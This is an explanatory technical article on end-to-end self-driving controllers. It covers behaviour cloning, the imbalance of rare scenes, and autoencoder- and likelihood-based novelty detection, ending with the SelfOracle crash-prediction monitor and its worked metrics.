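# Detecting unfamiliar scenes and reweighting training data in end-to-end self-driving

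## How driving models learn from recordings, and why rare scenes cause trouble

An end-to-end driving controller is a neural network that turns camera images, and sometimes other sensor readings, into a steering command or a path for the car to follow. It replaces a chain of separately engineered modules for finding objects, predicting their movement, planning a path and steering with one model trained for the final output. Most of these controllers learn by copying recorded driving, so they inherit any gaps in the recordings. Researchers have tried two main ways to deal with these gaps. They build detectors that flag scenes unlike the training data, and they give recordings of unusual situations more weight in training. Both approaches often use the network's latent representation, the list of numbers that summarises a scene inside the network.

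### Copying a driver

The usual training method is behaviour cloning, which is ordinary regression. Each example pairs what the sensors recorded with what the driver did at that moment, and training adjusts the network until its outputs come close to the driver's. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, write it like this:

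θ* = arg min over θ of Σᵢ ℓ( π(oᵢ, cᵢ; θ), aᵢ )

Here oᵢ is the observation (an image and the car's speed), cᵢ is a navigation command such as "turn left", aᵢ is the driver's action, π is the network with adjustable weights θ, and ℓ is a penalty for the gap between the network's action and the driver's.

The idea goes back to the late 1980s. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes a small network that steered a converted Chevrolet van along a 400-metre wooded path at half a metre per second. That first version learned from 1,200 computer-generated road images, without any human driving. A later version, described in his *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, learned in about five minutes while a person drove, with the live camera image as input and the person's steering as the target.

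In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) at NVIDIA applied the same method to about 72 hours of driving. Their network had about 250,000 weights and turned a single front-camera image into the number 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. (On a straight road, r is infinite but 1/r is zero.) Training minimised the mean squared difference between the network's 1/r and the driver's. Nobody trained the network to detect roads, yet its early layers responded to road outlines. On a picture of a forest with no road, the same layers produced mostly noise. This is only one picture, but it suggests why people later looked inside such networks for signs that a scene was unfamiliar.

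Newer models mostly predict waypoints, a series of future positions that a separate controller tracks. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers can check a path for collisions or for leaving the road before the car follows it, which is hard to do with a steering command alone. The latest family, vision-language-action models, adds a large language model. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents NVIDIA's version, which takes images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, generates a short text explaining the driving decision, and then produces 64 waypoints spaced a tenth of a second apart.

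Such a system looks very different from ALVINN, but it still learns first by imitating what people did on recorded drives. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the part of Alpamayo that produces motion learns by flow matching, in which training blends the recorded action a with random noise ε and the network has to predict the direction a − ε from the noise to the recording. NVIDIA then adds reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs.

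### Absent scenes and rare scenes

A cloned controller can fail in an unusual situation for two reasons, which people often confuse. The situation may be absent from the recordings, so nothing in training constrained the controller's output there. Or it may be present but so rare that it barely affects the average error that training minimises.

Suppose hard braking makes up 2% of frames. It then supplies 2% of the terms in an averaged loss:

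L = 0.98 × L(ordinary) + 0.02 × L(braking)

Suppose a change to the weights would lower the squared error on ordinary frames by 0.001 and raise it on braking frames by 0.04. The average error would change by −0.00098 + 0.0008 = −0.00018. Because the loss falls, training accepts the change, even though the error on braking frames rises forty times as much as the error on ordinary frames falls. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) describes the same trade-off in general terms, noting that a model optimised for average accuracy may perform worse on rare hard cases in order to imitate common easy ones more precisely.

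Braking frames can make up 2% of the terms in the loss but a much larger share of its total. If the typical error on braking frames is five times the error on ordinary ones, squaring makes each braking term 25 times as large, and braking accounts for about a third of the loss. With absolute error, which many driving researchers prefer, the share is about 9%. The choice of loss function therefore weights the data to some extent even without deliberate reweighting.

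Rare scenes make up far less than 2% of real driving. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues at Waymo, 2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for difficult situations such as animals on the road, cyclists losing control and emergency vehicles blocking a lane. An automatic filter kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers cut that to about 0.03% of the total. Public datasets are also imbalanced, though less severely. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of simple straight driving in nuScenes, a standard benchmark, at roughly 75%.

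Collecting more of the same kind of driving doesn't necessarily help. Codevilla and colleagues trained controllers on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving in the CARLA simulator. In most of their test scenarios, 10 hours gave the best results, including in dense traffic and in a town and weather absent from the training data. They attribute this to common behaviour growing faster than variety as the dataset grew. They also found that the controller reacted better to other vehicles whose model and colour were more common in training. The training drives came from a program with full knowledge of the simulated world, and the town was small, so the exact hours shouldn't carry over to real fleets. Six years and several generations of models later, *Alpamayo-R1* still describes imitation-trained driving as brittle in safety-critical situations where examples are sparse.

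Scenes that are rare in the training data need a different remedy from scenes that are missing from it. Giving hard-braking frames fifty times their normal weight can change what the network learns about braking, but reweighting does nothing for a scene with no examples. A novelty detector can catch missing scenes but may miss rare ones. If the training data contain a few hundred hard-braking frames, the detector may not flag a new one that the controller still handles badly.

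### How small errors carry a car off the map

Some scenes missing from the recordings arise from the controller's own errors. Human drivers keep to the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few images taken half a metre from the centre. A controller that makes a slight error can end up in such a position, where it has little training and may err again.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound. If a controller errs with probability ε in the states an expert visits, then over T steps of driving for itself it can make up to T²ε mistakes on average. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, which is ten seconds at ten decisions a second, the bound is 10 mistakes, compared with an expected 0.1 if errors didn't affect later inputs. This is a worst case, and a controller that can steer back from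 a small drift will do much better.

Nearly everyone therefore trains the model in some way to recover when it drifts off course. Pomerleau shifted each camera image in software to make 14 extra views, as if the van were further left or right, and corrected the steering target for each. He also kept a pool of 200 examples and regularly discarded those with the lowest error, so that training on a long straight stretch would not make the network worse at curves. This early method resembles today's reweighting methods. Bojarski and colleagues took off-centre views from two side cameras and set the steering target to bring the car back within two seconds. They also included extra frames of curves.

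Ross and colleagues proposed a more general method called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learned controller drives, an expert labels the states it reaches with the right action, and training restarts on the enlarged dataset. Under their assumptions, the number of mistakes grows roughly in proportion to T instead of T². Tampuu and colleagues note, however, that keeping an expert in the loop is expensive and that there is no limit to the ways a controller can fail.

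### Autoencoders and latent variables

Detecting an unfamiliar scene requires comparing it with the training data. Comparing raw pixels works poorly because the same street at noon and at dusk differs in almost every pixel. An autoencoder uses one network, the encoder, to compress an image x into a short list of numbers z, and a second network, the decoder, to try to rebuild the image from z alone. Because z is much smaller than x, training forces the two networks to keep the patterns that recur across the dataset, and they will often do a poor job of rebuilding an image that lacks those patterns.

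A variational autoencoder (VAE) replaces the single list z with a probability distribution. For each latent variable j the encoder outputs a mean μⱼ and a variance σⱼ². The network then draws a sample,

zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼ εⱼ, with εⱼ drawn from a standard normal distribution,

and the decoder rebuilds the image from the sample. Writing the sample this way keeps the randomness in εⱼ, so that training can still adjust μⱼ and σⱼ by following gradients. The loss for one image has two parts:

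Loss(x) = E[ −log p(x | z) ] + KL( q(z | x) ‖ N(0, I) )

The expectation runs over samples z from the encoder's distribution q(z | x). It is the reconstruction term, and for a decoder with fixed Gaussian noise it amounts to the squared pixel difference between the image and its reconstruction, up to a scale and a constant. The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the encoder's distribution for this image lies from a standard normal distribution. With independent latent variables it has a simple form:

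KL = ½ Σⱼ ( μⱼ² + σⱼ² − ln σⱼ² − 1 )

A latent variable with mean 0 and variance 1 adds nothing to the KL term, but it also carries no information about the image. One with mean 2 and variance 0.25 adds about 2.3. Without the KL term, the encoder could shrink every variance towards zero and place the means anywhere, which would make the model a plain autoencoder again. If the KL term dominates, the latent variables carry no information. Training settles between these extremes, and many users multiply the KL term by a factor to shift the balance.

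This objective has no term for driving, and its reconstruction term weights every pixel equally, so a large patch of sky counts for more than a child at the kerb. One solution is to train the latent variables for the driving task as well, as in a 2018 network that reserves one of them for the steering command.

### Uncertainty that data can cure, and uncertainty it can't

A prediction can be uncertain because the model has had too little relevant data. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more recordings of the right kind reduce it. A prediction can also be uncertain because the inputs allow more than one answer. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and more recordings with the same inputs won't remove it. Guan and colleagues give the example of a turn across traffic without a protecting signal, where a driver may reasonably wait, creep forward or go.

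In symbols, if θ ranges over the networks that fit the training data about equally well, the variance of the action y for input x splits into two pieces:

Var(y | x) = E over θ [ Var(y | x, θ) ] + Var over θ [ E(y | x, θ) ]

A common way to estimate both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is to train several networks, for example five, from different random starting points. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread that each network predicts, and epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the networks' predictions. If all five networks give even odds on waiting and going, the uncertainty is aleatoric because their predictions match. It is epistemic if two networks assign nearly all the probability to waiting and the other three assign nearly all of it to going.

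What counts as irreducible depends on the model's inputs. Pomerleau reported that ALVINN, on reaching a fork, could output two very different directions and swing between them. Adding a navigation command to the inputs fixes this, whereas training on more camera images of forks would not.

Five networks trained on the same recordings can share a mistake, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. Perhaps for that reason, *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) scores a scene's training value with separate terms for the model's epistemic uncertainty and the scene's distance from the existing training data.

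### Measuring driving and measuring alarms

An open-loop test feeds a recording to the model and compares its output with what the driver did. The output never moves the car, so the test is easy to run and repeat, but it can't measure how errors compound. In a closed-loop test, the model drives, in simulation or on a road, and its errors change what the cameras record next.

The usual open-loop score for planners is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the planned path and the driven one:

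ADE = (1/T) Σₜ ‖ pₜ − hₜ ‖

where pₜ is the planned position at time t and hₜ the recorded one. If a plan is off by 0.2, 0.6 and 1.3 metres at three successive points, its ADE is 0.7 metres. The score treats the recorded path as the only right answer, so a plan that passes an obstacle safely on the other side does badly. It can also reward a planner for little more than extrapolating the car's own speed, a shortcut that *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) documents on nuScenes.

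Open-loop scores are only somewhat reliable as a guide to closed-loop driving. In a 2018 comparison of 45 models by Codevilla and others, summarised by Tampuu and colleagues, squared error had a correlation of only 0.39 with closed-loop success, while absolute error had a correlation of more than 0.6. At Waymo, Xu and colleagues had people rate alternative paths in difficult scenes, then scored 19 submitted planners by how well they matched the preferred paths. Average displacement error (ADE) correlated only loosely with those scores, and one planner with among the best ADEs scored well below most of the others.

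Alarms need different measures. Say a failure monitor, a component that estimates whether the controller is about to go wrong, watches 1,000 scenes, and the controller fails in 20 of them:

| | Controller failed | Controller coped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| No alarm | 5 | 945 | 950 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of alarms that were right, 15 of 50, or 30%. Recall is the share of failures that set off an alarm, 15 of 20, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is 35 of 980, about 3.6%. Accuracy is useless here because a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right in 98% of scenes, more than this monitor's 96%.

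All these figures depend on the alarm threshold. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold because it measures how often a random failure scores higher than a random non-failure. If two failures score 0.9 and 0.4 and three non-failures score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the failure scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

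AUROC doesn't depend on how common failures are, which makes it useful for comparing monitors but easy to overinterpret. If the controller failed once in 10,000 scenes instead of once in 50, a monitor with the recall and false-alarm rate from the table would catch 75 of the 100 failures in a million scenes and raise about 35,700 false alarms. Its precision would drop from 30% to about 0.2%, but its AUROC would stay the same.

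## Detecting unfamiliar scenes in recorded camera images

Many detectors of unfamiliar scenes rely on an autoencoder's tendency to reconstruct unfamiliar images poorly. Researchers usually test these detectors on recordings by training them on frames from one set of conditions and counting how many frames from another set they flag. The results depend heavily on how different the two sets are.

### Early detectors

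Pomerleau (1992), in *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, added a second set of outputs to ALVINN, one for each of the 960 pixels in its input image. Training adjusted the network to steer like the person at the wheel and also to reproduce the image, using the same small group of hidden units for both jobs. From a few hundred training images, those units came to encode mainly road edges and lane markings. To compare the input I with the reconstruction R, he used a correlation coefficient:

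ρ(I, R) = ( mean(I × R) − mean(I) × mean(R) ) / ( σ_I σ_R )

The reconstruction error is 1 − ρ. The test drive covered a quarter of a mile, from a single-lane path like the one in training, past an intersection, to a two-lane street. The correlation between reconstruction error and steering error (the gap between the network's turn and a person's) was 0.92. One short drive with one lasting change of road can produce a correlation this high even if reconstruction error ranks ordinary frames poorly.

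Pomerleau also used the score while driving. The van slowed down when the reconstruction got worse. When he had separate networks for different types of road, the system steered with whichever network reconstructed the current image best. It drove on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles an hour.

He chose correlation because it ignores overall brightness and contrast. If the reconstruction is identical to the input except half as bright everywhere, their correlation ρ is still 1. He wanted to ignore changes in lighting, whereas the main experiment of 2018, described below, aimed to detect them as novel.

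In *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, Richter and Roy (2017) used a neural network to drive a small robot car and an autoencoder to check whether each camera image was novel. If it was, the car switched to a slower, safe policy, which also let it collect training data in the new place. In familiar types of environment, the network drove 50% faster than the safe policy. Chen, Yoon and Shao (2019) report in *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* that an image counted as novel if its squared reconstruction error was above the 99th percentile of errors on the training images. The car drove through hallways, which look much alike, and Richter and Roy expected this pixel-by-pixel error to work less well as a measure of novelty on more varied images.

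### A controller and a detector in one network

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving with Novelty Detection*, also trained one network to steer and to rebuild its input, but they used a VAE and images from a full-size car. (They used the latent variables to resample the training data as well, which a later section covers.)

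Their encoder takes an image 66 pixels high and 200 wide with three colour channels, or 39,600 numbers in total. Five convolutional layers, which respond to local patterns, and two fully connected layers reduce these to a mean and a variance for each of 25 latent variables. The team also tried 15, 50, 100 and 400 variables, but 25 gave the best fit with realistic reconstructions.

Training ties one of the 25 variables to steering. Its target is the curvature of the path that the human drove, the same 1/r that Bojarski and colleagues used, calculated here as the car's turning rate divided by its speed. The other 24 have no assigned meaning. The decoder rebuilds the image from all 25, and the loss has three parts:

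Loss = 0.033 × L_steer + 0.1 × L_image + 0.001 × L_KL

L_steer is the mean squared error in curvature, L_image is the mean absolute pixel error, and L_KL is the KL term of an ordinary VAE. The three terms have different scales, so a larger weight doesn't mean that a term matters more. Amini and colleagues chose the weights so that no term would dominate the others.

The researchers recorded about four hours of driving around Boston in a Toyota Prius and used three quarters of it for training. They kept only stretches where the car held its lane, which left out turns and lane changes. Side cameras about 60 centimetres from the central one supplied off-centre views with corrected steering.

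Rebuilding the image makes the steering predictions slightly less accurate. The steering loss on validation data was roughly 4.4, compared with 3.8 for a plain network with almost the same layers. That is about 16% higher, although the paper by Amini and colleagues gives 14%. They equate it with a mean error of 1.4 degrees at the steering wheel and regard the two networks as roughly equal. The comparison was open-loop, so it doesn't show whether the two would hold a lane equally well.

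### Scoring a frame

To score a frame, the encoder runs once and outputs its 25 means and variances. The program draws 20 sets of latent values from those distributions and decodes each set, which gives 20 slightly different versions of the image. For every pixel p, it takes the mean m_p and the standard deviation s_p of the 20 versions and compares them with the real pixel x_p:

D(x) = average over p of |x_p − m_p| / s_p

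Dividing by s_p gives less weight to errors in parts of the image where the model is uncertain. An error of 0.1 counts for less in a patch of foliage, where the 20 versions vary a lot, than on plain asphalt, where they agree.

A frame counts as novel if D exceeds the 95th percentile of scores on the training frames. This rule therefore flags one training frame in twenty, which would mean frequent false alarms for a camera recording 30 frames a second.

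The network trained only on daytime driving. In testing, 97% of frames recorded at night scored above the threshold, as did 100% of frames from episodes in which the camera's white balance was wrong, a common fault in that sensor. Amini and colleagues don't report how often frames from daytime drives outside the training set scored above the threshold. Without that figure, it's hard to know how much of the 97% was due to darkness and how much would have occurred on any new drive.

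### How much the night test proves

Night differs from day in nearly every pixel, so flagging frames with low average brightness might have worked just as well, and average colour might have exposed the white-balance fault. Amini and colleagues report no such baseline. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) recommends a similar check for anomaly detectors, fitting a simple model to the same data, such as a normal distribution with a full covariance matrix, and comparing the deep model's results with it. The 97% is good evidence that D responds to a drastic change of lighting but weak evidence that it would respond to an overturned lorry in daylight.

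Small objects are harder to detect because D averages over the whole image. Suppose a pedestrian covers 200 of the 13,200 pixels, about 1.5%, and the ratio rises from 1 to 10 at those pixels but stays at 1 elsewhere. The frame's score then rises only to about 1.14. Ordinary variation between frames could easily hide a rise that small, whereas darkness can shift the ratio across almost the whole image.

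Dividing by s_p can also make a larger error look more familiar. A pixel with an error of 0.3 and a predicted deviation of 0.05 scores 6, while a pixel with an error of 0.4 and a deviation of 0.2 scores only 2. This is sensible if the model has learned that the second pixel varies a lot in familiar scenes. But s_p depends on the variances that the encoder outputs for the current image, and training doesn't constrain those variances for images unlike the training data. If an unfamiliar scene leads to large variances, which are themselves a sign of novelty, s_p grows and lowers the score, partly canceling the effect of large errors.

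D leaves out the penalty of ln s_p for wide predictions that a full Gaussian log-likelihood would include. Adding it wouldn't change the order in this example. The first pixel's squared term is 18 and the second's is 2, and the penalty would narrow that gap of 16 by only ln 4, or about 1.4.

The pixel uncertainties were greatest around neighbouring vehicles, at the distant horizon and on snow beside the road. Amini and colleagues explain that 25 latent variables are too few to encode such details. D is therefore least sensitive around other vehicles, where a safety engineer would presumably want high sensitivity.

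A more basic limitation is that D measures how unusual an image is, not how badly the controller will steer. A network might steer well at night on a street with bright lane markings, and every alarm there would be unnecessary. The team published no steering errors for the night frames. They did link uncertainty to steering errors in other test images, but they used the uncertainty of the steering prediction, not D. The mean uncertainty was 0.00093 for the images with the best steering predictions and 0.017 for those with the worst, about 18 times as high. Most of the images with the worst predictions showed the car at a sharp angle to the road, a rare view in training.

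### Checking only what affects the steering

One way to avoid alarms about irrelevant details is to remove those details from an image before checking it. Chen and colleagues point out that the shape of the clouds or the colour of a shop sign shouldn't affect steering, yet an autoencoder has to rebuild both. So they first pass each image through the steering network and apply VisualBackProp, a saliency method, which maps the pixels that contributed most to the output. It does this by combining the coarse activations of the network's deeper layers with the finer ones of its shallower layers. With a properly trained steering network, the map highlights features such as the edge of the road. The map from a control network trained on random steering angles didn't highlight them in the same way.

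A small autoencoder, with layers of 64, 16 and 64 units, then rebuilds the map instead of the photograph. Chen and colleagues also replaced squared error with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches x and y by brightness, contrast and pattern:

SSIM(x, y) = (2μ_x μ_y + c₁)(2σ_xy + c₂) / ( (μ_x² + μ_y² + c₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + c₂) )

Here μ is a patch's mean, σ² is its variance and σ_xy is the covariance of the two patches, while c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. A score of 1 means a perfect match. In their example, a noisy copy of a road image and a brightened copy had almost the same squared error, 91.7 and 90.6, but the SSIM was 0.64 for the noisy copy and 0.98 for the brightened one.

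The team trained the detector on the Udacity dataset, more than 45,000 images of real driving in Mountain View, California. It flagged all 500 test images from a model car on an indoor track. The average similarity between map and reconstruction was about 0.7 for unused Udacity images and almost 0 for the indoor ones. Using raw photographs and squared error instead separated the two groups much less clearly. However, an indoor track looks drastically different from a Californian street. When the team instead added noise to Udacity images, the gap was smaller because some lane markings remained visible in the maps.

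The method can miss anything the controller doesn't respond to. If a child at the kerb has no influence on the steering output, the child should be missing from the saliency map, and the autoencoder has nothing unusual to reconstruct. Saliency maps can also mislead. Bairouk, Maras and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Latent Pathways*, note that experiments have cast doubt on several popular saliency methods because some highlighted regions reflected the dataset rather than the model's reasoning. The team, which included two members of the 2018 group, built a later VAE steering model and examined its latent variables directly. Their tool moves one variable up and down by two standard deviations, subtracts the two decoded images and uses a segmentation network to label the pixels that changed most. This helps engineers interpret the controller but doesn't warn them about unfamiliar scenes.

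A follow-up by Chen, Yoon and Shao, *Task-Aware Novelty Detection for Visual-based Deep Learning in Autonomous Systems*, no longer uses reconstruction. Its detector takes the saliency map and ten numbers from the steering network's last hidden layer and learns to predict the size of the steering error. The training data includes images with small adversarial changes, calculated to cause steering errors. In one example, a change too small to see moved the predicted angle from 0 to 26 degrees.

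They then brightened ordinary road images in steps, as strong sun might. The steering error and the new detector's score both rose, but the change did not show in the reconstruction losses of the autoencoders they compared it with. This failure is more dangerous than a needless alarm at night, because the controller got worse without any warning. It also counts against their earlier choice of SSIM, which they had favoured partly because it barely reacts to brightening. They had reasoned that convolutional networks tend to cope with brightness better than with noise.

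### Monitoring selected latent variables

A car can respond better to an alarm that indicates what has changed. In heavy rain, for instance, it might switch from a camera-based controller to one that uses radar. *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector designed to identify such changes. After training, the detector uses only the latent variables, so it doesn't need a decoder.

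A β-VAE multiplies the KL term in the loss by a factor β, usually greater than 1. The larger penalty tends to concentrate information in a few latent variables, ideally with a separate variable for each feature of the scene. Ramakrishna and colleagues chose 30 variables and β = 1.4. They grouped drives from the CARLA simulator so that either rain or brightness varied most within a group, then selected five variables to monitor based on how much each variable's KL term fluctuated. They used the one most sensitive to rain as the rain indicator and another as the brightness indicator.

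The novelty score is the average KL term of the five variables. The program converts each frame's score into a p-value, the share of 2,000 reserved training frames that score at least as high. One low p-value means little, so it combines the last 20:

M = ∫₀¹ ∏ᵢ ( ε pᵢ^(ε−1) ) dε

M is about 0.12 if all 20 p-values are 0.5, and about 12 million if they are all 0.05. For each frame, the program adds log M to a running total and subtracts a fixed amount. It raises the alarm when the total passes a threshold.

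In the simulated tests, rain or brightness jumped from inside the training range to outside it, for example from 40% to 60% rain when the training data only went up to 50%. The detector that monitored only selected latent variables had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 97%, while detectors that used all of them scored between 69% and 90%. Those detectors also had different settings, but with 30 variables and β = 1 in both cases, monitoring five variables instead of all 30 raised F1 from 86% to 96%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from selecting variables rather than from the higher β.

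The higher β may have mattered more for the feature that the detector handled worst. The lower of its two sensitivities, to rain and to brightness, was 96% with β = 1.4 and 63% with β = 1. (The paper swaps the formulas for precision and recall. This leaves F1 unchanged, but the sensitivity figures may really be precision.)

On a new stretch of road where rain and brightness stayed within the training range, the main alarm went off but neither indicator did, which correctly pointed to some other cause. Even so, the latent variables were far from cleanly separated. The team's best model scored 0.0018 on the mutual information gap, which reaches 1 when one variable captures each feature completely and no other variable carries information about it. The team could vary rain and brightness independently in the simulator, but light and weather change together on real roads, so the indicators would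 probably be harder to tell apart there.

Waiting for evidence from several frames also delays the alarm. The average delay was 12.6 frames, or nearly a second at the simulator's rate of 13 frames per second. The simulated car moved at only half a metre per second, but a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would cover more than 13 metres during that delay.

The test on real photographs was very small. Ramakrishna and colleagues trained the detector on four scenes from the nuImages dataset that contained both traffic and pedestrians, and counted a scene as novel if either was missing. The detector flagged 65 of 70 frames in one novel sequence and none of 30 frames in an ordinary one. The five misses came at the start, before enough evidence had built up. A street without pedestrians is hardly a hazard, so the test shows that the detector has some sensitivity to the content of real scenes,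 but gives very little evidence that it can detect danger. The team describes the results as preliminary and had trouble finding real sequences in which only one feature changed, which their method of choosing variables requires.

### Foreign images with high likelihood

A VAE is a generative model, so it learns a probability distribution over images. Another detector could therefore flag images to which the model assigns a low likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail. They trained VAEs, PixelCNNs (which predict an image pixel by pixel) and flows (reversible transformations that give exact likelihoods) on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then tested the models on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. All three kinds of model assigned higher likelihoods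 to the house numbers than to the photographs they had trained on.

Nalisnick and colleagues report likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more likely image. One of their flow models, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, averaged 3.46 on CIFAR-10 photographs it had not seen and 2.39 on house numbers. Each image contains 3,072 values, so the average house number came out about 3,300 bits more likely. Images of a single flat colour were more likely still, at 0.59. The gap was present throughout training, and averaging five separately trained models barely changed it. A model trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10 photographs as more likely than house numbers.

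A model with one dimension shows how this can happen. Suppose the training data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model learns it perfectly. For any other data with mean 0 and variance v, the average log-likelihood is

−½ ln(2π) − v/2

The training data have v = 1. Foreign data bunched around the mean with v = 0.25 score 0.375 higher, even though they clearly follow a different distribution. Over 3,072 independent dimensions, the advantage adds up to 1,152 in natural-log units. Nalisnick and colleagues derived a more general approximation for foreign data q and training data p* with the same mean:

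E_q[log p] − E_p*[log p] ≈ ½ Tr( H (Σ_q − Σ_p*) )

Here Σ_q and Σ_p* are the covariance matrices of the two datasets, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the model's log-likelihood at their common mean. Where the log-likelihood curves downwards, as it does around a peak, lower variance in the foreign data makes the right-hand side positive. The house-number images in SVHN have roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10 and lower variance in all three colour channels, so SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, as the paper puts it. The formula also correctly predicts that images become more likely when they are made greyer, which reduces their variance.

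*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) likewise describes the failure as most pronounced when the unfamiliar data are simpler than the training data. In driving, thick fog, a dirty lens or the blank side of a lorry filling the view could produce simple images, and an alarm would matter in all three situations. The experiments used general image collections rather than road scenes, so the size of the effect on a car's camera is uncertain.

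One remedy is to treat unusually high likelihoods as suspicious too. In many dimensions, the point of highest density can be very unlike a typical sample. For example, nearly all samples from a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions lie about 55 units from the origin, although the density is highest at the origin. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore tests whether the likelihood of new inputs is close to the values usual for training data. The test detected the foreign images in several of the difficult pairings from 2018. It can't detect foreign images whose likelihoods match those of the training data.

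Other remedies change the training. Nalisnick and colleagues' 2018 paper cites Choi and Jang, who trained several generative models and combined their likelihoods into a different criterion, and Hendrycks and colleagues, who included examples of outliers in training. For driving, the second approach would require outliers that resemble the unexpected scenes a car will meet, which are hard to list in advance.

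### Simple images and reconstruction scores

The 2018 result was about likelihoods, so it doesn't automatically apply to reconstruction errors. But simple images are also easy to reconstruct. When Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary autoencoder on the Udacity street images, it reconstructed the plainer images from their indoor track with smaller errors than its own training images, so an alarm for high errors couldn't catch the indoor images.

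Adding a distance in latent space can help, as *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) shows. If the training images have latent codes with mean μ and covariance Σ, the Mahalanobis distance of a new code z is

√( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) )

This distance measures how far an image's code z lies from the average code, relative to the spread of the training codes in that direction. An image that is easy to rebuild can still have an unusual code. The distance takes little extra computation, whereas an earlier method had to search the training set for the nearest codes each time.

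The evidence about the score D of Amini and colleagues is indirect. It marked 97% of night images as novel, although their frequent darkness and low contrast might have made them pass as familiar. Perhaps a decoder trained only on daylight can't produce a dark enough picture. Daytime fog could be harder to detect because the decoder may reproduce a pale, even image quite accurately, and the threshold catches only high values of D. A second threshold for unusually low values would be easy to add, but it would cause additional false alarms.

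The detector of Ramakrishna and colleagues is also one-sided, because its p-value is low only when the KL terms are unusually large. Even a very strange scene would get a p-value near 1 and pass as ordinary if its image left all five monitored variables close to mean 0 and variance 1.

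## Simulator tests of whether alarms come before a crash

Recordings of careful human driving contain no crashes, so researchers can use them to test whether a detector flags night or snow, but not whether its alarms would help prevent a crash. In a simulator, the controller drives and sometimes leaves the road, so researchers can check whether an alarm preceded each failure by enough time to act. They can also repeat the same lap in sun, fog and snow, and count the alarms on stretches where nothing went wrong.

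### SelfOracle

Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested in a simulator whether a monitor called SelfOracle raises alarms before a crash. SelfOracle uses the front-camera images that the controller receives, but no other information about the controller. An autoencoder learns to rebuild images from normal, sunny driving, and the novelty score is the mean squared pixel error between an image and its rebuilt version. SelfOracle averages this score over several frames so that one odd frame doesn't set off an alarm.

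The 2018 VAE detector took its threshold straight from the 95th percentile of its training scores. SelfOracle instead fits a Gamma distribution to the errors e from normal driving:

f(e) = β^α e^(α−1) exp(−βe) / Γ(α)

Here α sets the shape of the curve, β sets its scale, and the gamma function Γ(α) makes the total probability 1. If the error at each pixel is roughly normal, the sum of the squared errors roughly follows a Gamma distribution. The user chooses a tolerable false-alarm rate ε, and the threshold is the value that errors exceed with probability ε under the fitted curve. In one of the team's examples, α is 15 and β is 392, which gives a mean error of 0.038. The threshold is then about 0.056 for a 5% false-alarm rate and about 0.065 for a 1% rate.

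A fitted curve can also supply thresholds for very low rates, such as one in 10,000, but these depend heavily on the shape of its tail. (Conformal methods, which a later section covers, avoid assuming a shape.)

The tests used three steering networks in a simulator from the online school Udacity. One was DAVE-2, the design that Bojarski and colleagues published in 2016. Each network drove two laps of three tracks in eight conditions, for a total of 72 simulations. The conditions were normal sun, a day-night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the day-night cycle combined with each kind of weather. A failure was counted when the car hit something or left the road, and the simulator then put the car back.

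An alarm counted as correct only if it came within a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the failure. At its top speed of 30 miles an hour, the car travels more than 50 metres in four seconds.

With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the VAE version of SelfOracle gave a timely alarm for 405 of 526 failures, or 77%. It raised false alarms in 4.6% of windows in sunny driving and 12% in the altered conditions, where it gave 1,027 false alarms and 405 correct ones, a precision of 28%. With the threshold set for 1%, false alarms in sunny driving fell to 0.2% of windows, but the system predicted only 56% of failures. The paper's introduction pairs the 77% with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but its detailed results contradict this.

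A much simpler autoencoder with one hidden layer did about as well, predicting 72% of failures at the 5% setting and 60% at the 1% setting. Another version used a recurrent network to predict each frame from the previous ones. It ranked the windows well, with an AUROC of 0.92, the same as the VAE's, but it predicted only 10% of failures at the 5% setting because the fitted threshold was far too high.

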